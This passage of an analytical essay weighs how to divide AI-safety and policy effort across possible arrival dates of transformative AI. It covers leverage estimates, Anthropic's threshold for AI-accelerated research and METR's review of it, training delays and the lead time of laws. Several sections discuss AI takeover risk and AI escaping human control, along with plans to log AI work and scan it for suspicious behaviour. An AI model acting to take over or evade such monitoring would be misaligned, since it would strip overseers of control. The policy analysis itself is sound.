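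Some work also has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth, and researchers may need to answer one question before they can ask the next. Adding staff doesn't speed this up much. This is a reason to begin early on work meant for a late arrival, although Ord was less certain of it than of his other arguments. The examples he found in business suggested allowing at most a couple of years for such delays.

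Forethought lists several kinds of effort that are useful mainly if AI arrives late. They include outreach to school and university students and support for candidates for junior political office, who may need a decade to gain influence over AI policy. Forethought also lists building up AI safety research in China, which would take years and would matter more if Chinese companies overtook American ones. A government or charity that waits until it is sure of late arrival will have lost some of the time these projects need.

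### Does work today add to future work or create it?

Cotton-Barratt tried to measure the balance by comparing "soon", meaning the twenty years from 2015, with "later", meaning the fifty years after that. If work done now simply adds to whatever other people will do, then:

value of work on soon / value of work on later = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here n is how well today's work fits the problem people will eventually face, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

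The answer reverses if work done now creates future work. Suppose effort grows exponentially and today's effort drives that growth. Adding 1% to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison therefore depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that later arrival had received three times as much, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

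Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between these extremes and took the results as a weak reason to put more effort into preparing for early arrival. The inputs were very uncertain. Estimates of how much more effort the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and this alone moves the direct-work ratio from about 0.5 to 10. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

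Ord now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within twenty years, so the first ratio has risen from 0.22 to above 1. If it were 1 and the other estimates stayed the same, direct work on early arrival would be 15 times as valuable, and work that creates future work would be 3 times as valuable. The other estimates have surely changed too, because researchers have done far more work aimed at early arrival since 2015. But anyone who still favours late dates can no longer rely on a low chance of early arrival as their argument.

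### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought's note estimates leverage for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates two ways of doing good:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in the chance that AI takes over × value of the future if it doesn't

value of improving the future = improvement in the future if AI doesn't take over × chance that it doesn't

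Discussions of leverage often leave out the second factor in each line. Preventing an AI takeover does less good if people then lose most of the future's value in some other way, for example through a war or a dictatorship. Two people, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of avoiding four such failures, assuming AI doesn't take over. Each cell gives Mia's estimate and then Will's:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
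|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

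Mia and Will both estimate that the future would be most valuable if AI research is automated in 2035. Its value would be about 30% higher than with automation in 2027 on Mia's figures, and 55% higher on Will's. The note gives Mia's result for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16.

Mia's reasoning about dictatorship shows why the middle date does best. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that lead, and thinks there would then be about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2045 she lowers the American coup risk to 7% because she expects slower progress and better preparation, but she raises China's chance of leading to 50%, which alone adds 25 percentage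 points.

Forethought acknowledges that these judgements about politics two decades away are guesses. Before the exercise, Mia and Will had thought the future would probably be best if AI came late. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, might have put 2027 first. The numbers are therefore poor evidence that 2035 is the best date to work on. The method is more useful, because it shows what someone has to believe to favour one date over another.

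For example, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.55 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do that. If they could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 case, their leverage in that case would be about 1.5 on Mia's figures, the same as in the first example, and 1.3 on Will's.

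Funders are in a different position, and Forethought advises them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. If AI comes soon, it expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money, because new organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With more time, funders could build those organisations and might also be able to pay for large amounts of work by AI that is as capable as a person and still under control. On Mia's figures, a funder who could reduce the risk equally on all three dates would have leverage of 0.77, 1 and 0.57. With probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the best division would be about 20%, 51% and 29%.

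For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2045. It expects a better chance of avoiding takeover by then, because more people will have worked on the problem for longer. It can't tell whether improvements would be easier or harder to make. People would understand the problems better, but today's specialists might have much less influence over the AI's developers, especially if it were a government project.

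### Who is hedging and who is betting

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks the specialists who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see how they divide their effort. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours said it was "taking a bet" when it shifted its focus towards AI risk, though it was betting on AI over other causes as well as on early arrival.

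Ord himself gave up on slow projects too easily. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was too little time to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. But that reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth, so a book is still the better choice if, finished in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also sees the current neglect of AI safety as a reason to do direct work now, and thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

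Ord makes the argument more strongly in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. The risk that AI comes too soon might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, but that hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine feeling foolish when AI makes years of their work useless. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried instead about embarrassment for people who prepared for early arrival, because if it had only a 1% chance, they would almost certainly look as if they had wasted their time.

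Ord still thinks governments are making the bigger mistake. He compares them with a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor can't pick the later date just because some experts find it credible. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, since they would take years to build.

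Some readers doubt that specialists are preparing well even for early arrival. One commenter on the essay argues that they do too little to delay AI and too much safety research, which is less likely to succeed in time if AI comes soon. The same commenter had seen almost no reports on how the other problems AI might cause could be solved in a few years. If these criticisms are right, specialists could be giving early arrival a great deal of attention without choosing work that would help.

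Specialists may also have good reason to focus heavily on early arrival if everyone else focuses on late arrival. Suppose governments provide nine-tenths of the total effort and devote 5% of theirs to early arrival, while specialists provide the other tenth and devote all of it to early arrival. Early arrival then gets only 14.5% of the total, less than half of its 31% share in the first example. Ord's criticism of specialists is strongest for work that governments won't do for them, such as founding research fields and training their own successors.

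### What faster progress does to the division

Forethought published its estimates in January 2026, ten months before METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That evidence mainly changes the probabilities. The table keeps the leverage figures from the first example and shows the best division if the findings are two or five times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives within five years:

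| Evidence | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Effort on arrival within 5 years | Effort on 5 to 15 years | Effort on later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before METR's report | 20% | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| Twice as likely if AI comes early | 33% | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Five times as likely | 56% | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Five times as likely, early leverage halved | 56% | 52% | 28% | 20% |

If the evidence is five times as likely under early arrival as under late arrival, keeping the old division would do as much harm as losing about a quarter of the budget. Even then, about 30% of the effort should still go to dates more than five years away. Ord's rule for slow projects also becomes stricter. A five-year project would have a 56% chance of finishing too late, so it would need to do about 2.25 times as much good as the best quick project, up from 1.25 times.

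The last row covers the possibility that early arrival may now be too close for effort to affect it as much. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought wrote, and it is now about thirteen months away, which is barely enough time for a new research group to hire its staff. The shorter time lowers leverage most for funders and newcomers, and least for people who already work inside AI companies or governments. But faster progress could also raise leverage if it makes early arrival more dangerous or if safety researchers can use the same AI to speed up their own work, so the net effect could go either way.

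The division also depends on which event the effort has to precede. AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, which is close to Forethought's earliest scenario. Ord argues in Wiblin's interview that even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, without the experience or trusted relationships that senior jobs require. He thinks gaining them could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. If he is right, people preparing for mass unemployment may have years longer than people trying to stop AI from escaping human control, so the two groups should weigh early dates differently.

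### One person and a whole community

A community can prepare for several arrival dates by having different people work on each, rather than having everyone split their time. Suppose an engineer at an AI company could do 6 units of good in a year spent on early arrival or 3 in a year spent on late arrival, while a student could do 1 or 4. If both split their time equally, they do a total of 3.5 units for each date. If the engineer works on early arrival and the student on late arrival, they do 6 units for early arrival and 4 for late. They can divide the work this way even if they agree completely about when AI will arrive. Splitting time may be even worse in practice, because each person would have to spend time learning both kinds of work.

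Ord gives the same advice in the interview. He says people who can achieve something now should carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to a senior position over a decade, shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Delaney suggests that people in AI companies and important government posts should concentrate on preparing for very early arrival, and school students on preparing for later arrival.

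Everyone might pick the same date, so a person choosing what to work on should compare p × L / x across periods, where x is the total effort already going to each period, and then adjust for their own abilities. Suppose specialists already spend 50% of their effort on arrival within five years, 30% on arrival in the ten years after that and 20% on later dates. With the probabilities and leverage from the first example, the value of a little more effort is 0.6 for the earliest period, 1.3 for the middle one and 1.4 for the latest. A newcomer with no special advantage should work on late arrival, even though it has the smallest share in the ideal division. If METR's findings are five times as likely if arrival is early as if it is later, the values become 1.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and the same newcomer should work on early arrival.

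Individuals can't do this calculation well without knowing what everyone else is doing, and hardly anyone has measured that. Large funders could find out fairly easily by asking the organisations they support when they expect each project to produce useful results. Unlike most individuals, funders could also correct an imbalance by funding work aimed at arrival dates that few people are preparing for.

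## Which preparations work whether the date is early or late?

A planner who divides effort between possible arrival dates needs a probability for each date, and one new report can change those probabilities a great deal. Planners can rely less on these probabilities if they look for measures that would work acceptably well for every credible date, and decide in advance which signs would justify expensive measures.

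### Planning for every credible date

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on a forecast. Analysts usually settle on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert's method starts with a plan, tries it in a large number of possible futures and looks for the ones in which it fails. The analysts then change the plan to deal with those failures and try again. They often compare plans by their regret:

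regret = value of the best available plan in that future − value of the plan chosen

The values in this example are only illustrative:

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme now | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Slow build-up | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Slow build-up, then a crash programme if agreed signs appear | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

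The last plan looks best because it funds the crash programme only when there is reason to. But its score for early arrival holds only if someone notices the signs in time. If nobody does, it scores 1, the same as the slow build-up. If the chance of noticing them in time is q, the plan's average regret for early arrival is 7 − 6q, which is lower than that of "some of each" only if q is above two-thirds.

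Comparing plans by regret also gives an arrival date with a 1% chance the same weight as one with a 60% chance. Planners still need rough probabilities to decide which futures to include, because almost any plan fails in some imaginable future.

Several proposals for AI would be useful on more than one date. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Measure | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival |
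|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Useful at once | Useful | Useful if they keep up with the technology |
| Better protection against theft of models | Partly ready | Ready | Ready, but needs renewing |
| A legal power to slow development, kept in reserve | Ready only if lawmakers hurry | Ready | Ready, and cheap until used |
| Training new researchers | Too slow | Useful | Very useful |
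| Detailed rules for today's models | Good fit | Partial fit | Probably the wrong technology |
| A long halt starting now | Might prevent a disaster | Buys time at a high price | Costs years of benefits |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he wants a law to require evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee, and his company has already begun working with some. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Anthropic's research arm wants the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing development. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to oppose either measure, because neither is much of a burden while the danger is distant.

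People who expect different dates disagree about the last row of the table. They may still be able to agree on a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a burdensome step if a specified sign appears. Those who expect a long wait can sign it because they believe they won't have to act on it for many years. A commitment also lets people settle the terms before they have a product to release or an election to win. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that people who wait for the uncertainty to clear will be left with only the bluntest and least effective responses.

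### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

AI companies have already tried conditional commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. One of the policy's triggers was the ability to speed up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner.

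Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the current version of this threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did without it over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

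The threshold's wording matters because doubling the rate of progress is a much larger change than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, making it 81-fold. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling researchers' productivity would raise yearly growth only to about 14-fold. Until April 2026, readers could interpret the threshold either way, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when it clarified the definition.

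Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, to pursue ambitious research on security, to test its models' alignment systematically and to publish its progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these plans as a commitment to pursue goals on a public roadmap, and Anthropic says those goals "are not hard commitments". Anthropic recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, such as making a strong case that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. It won't bind itself to these steps alone, because it thinks that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It has made some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

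The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity when Anthropic made this change, points out that the company could always revise its policy, although it had been easy to think otherwise. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is sound within its limits, but a commitment that the company can rewrite, and that requires no halt, gives outsiders much less assurance than the older wording appeared to.

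### Who reads the sign, and when

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

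METR read both versions and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's statement that most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed" for that date.

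The estimates kept rising through the autumn. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the September report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, through about 1.7, to about 1.9 in November. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its filing of 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened in the past. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, though the company said in its filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

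On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

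If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time. The words "or expect" are meant to prevent such delays, since faster research shows up on a benchmark only after it has produced a better model. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom.

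How well a trigger works depends on the measurement behind it and the people who interpret it. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and a threshold of 2 is well within that range. Suppose the errors in the estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. A company that acts when its estimate reaches 2 would then have a 50% chance of missing a true doubling. Acting at 1.5 would cut that chance to 11%, but it would raise the chance of a false alarm when the true figure is 1.2 from 2% to 23%.

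A false alarm is tolerable if it leads to better record-keeping and an outside review, but much less so if it stops all training. It therefore makes sense to set an early trigger for less disruptive measures and a later one for more disruptive measures. Anthropic's policy allows for this, suggesting that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding consequences. However, an easy measurement may track the wrong thing. Anyone with access can measure how much of the code added to Anthropic's own software is written by Claude, which is more than 80%, but a company whose AI writes all its code may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

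Even with better measurement, Anthropic would still judge whether it has met its own threshold, at a time when the answer may affect its share price. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. METR said readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic has given some power over this process to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers. An evaluator who could publish without Anthropic's permission would be a stronger check, although Anthropic reasonably worries that the details would help competitors go faster.

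### How much time a delay buys

A developer that isn't ready for its next model can postpone it. Amodei announced such a delay on 30 November, in an essay covered in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

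AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The loss is so large mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep finding better methods, and the run that starts in January can use them. Postponing one big run also doesn't affect the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which was not extra training compute.

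Competition would limit even a complete halt. If rivals carry on at the same speed:

delay to first arrival = length of the halt or the lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter

If a company with a three-month lead stopped all work for six weeks, transformative AI would first arrive six weeks later. If it stopped for a year, the delay would be only three months, and a pause by a company that was already behind would cause no delay. Rivals might also use a pause to hire the stopped company's staff or win its customers.

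Requiring companies to wait before using new models for AI research could delay progress more than a late start, because it slows the feedback between AI and AI research with each new model. Amodei proposes that a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland estimates would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

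The six weeks are also meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security. Whenever AGI arrives, the company needs that security in place before it trains the model it is meant to protect. If it finishes the work by January, the delay may be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much safer the extra weeks will make the model.

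Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing its lead. Neither knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. But anyone who thinks Lifland has a reasonable chance of being right has reason to start the diplomacy now, because an agreement would take a long time to reach.

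### The lead time of a law

American lawmakers have proposed stronger measures, but these would take a long time to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and if it took another year to pass, in the middle of 2029.

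Whether that is soon enough depends on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, before the law would take effect even on the faster schedule. Ord's distribution gives a less than 10% chance of transformative AI before July 2028. The median LEAP expert's date of 2050 would leave more than twenty years to spare. A late law could still govern what companies did with automated researchers and how quickly other developers caught up, but lawmakers couldn't count on it to control the first steps in automating AI research.

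Congress could reduce this risk by letting the parts start at different times. Companies that already work with outside evaluators could give government evaluators access fairly quickly, while an agency would need longer to hire experts and write rules about the pace of progress. Lawmakers could also grant the agency its powers now and set the exact limits later. In the meantime, voluntary arrangements like the one Anthropic has with its evaluators can cover some of the gap, but a company can withdraw from them.

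### What acting early can cost

Rules written early may fit the wrong technology. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, three years later a developer can get the same capabilities from about 4×10^24 FLOP, which the law doesn't cover. Even in 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Ord expects more basic changes if AI arrives in 2035, and he notes that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. He advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to the present.

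The usual remedy is to let a regulator update the limits, or to base the law on what a model can do. This makes the law last longer but requires the regulator to judge capabilities, which raises the same difficulties that Anthropic and METR had in judging acceleration. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap requires fewer contested judgements about safety, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it unless the regulator kept lowering it.

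Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. Delaying it by two months would then lead to about 1.7 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by more than 1.25 points. Short delays are therefore much easier to justify than long ones, if they reduce the risk at all.

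A false alarm can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people have heard of the scenario *AI 2027*, and much of the press reported it as a precise prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. The same group's latest forecasts for 2027 have increased this risk, and by its own figures the year could easily end without AI that can do all white-collar work.

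If 2027 ends without AGI, people should trust those forecasts less, but it wouldn't show that the danger had passed. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 25% chance of arriving from 2028 to 2030, and a 25% chance of arriving later. If it doesn't arrive by the end of 2027 and nothing else changes, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 50%.

Forecasters can limit the damage by giving the whole range whenever they name a year, although they can't stop a newspaper from printing only the year. Governments can protect themselves better by choosing measures they wouldn't regret if AGI came late, such as better security against theft. When they need an expensive measure, they can wait for a specified sign before starting it and publish in advance what would lead them to lift it. Astronomers were able to withdraw their warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 within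 weeks, but no single observation is likely to rule out the danger from AI. A government would therefore have to set a date for reviewing each measure as well as a condition for ending it.
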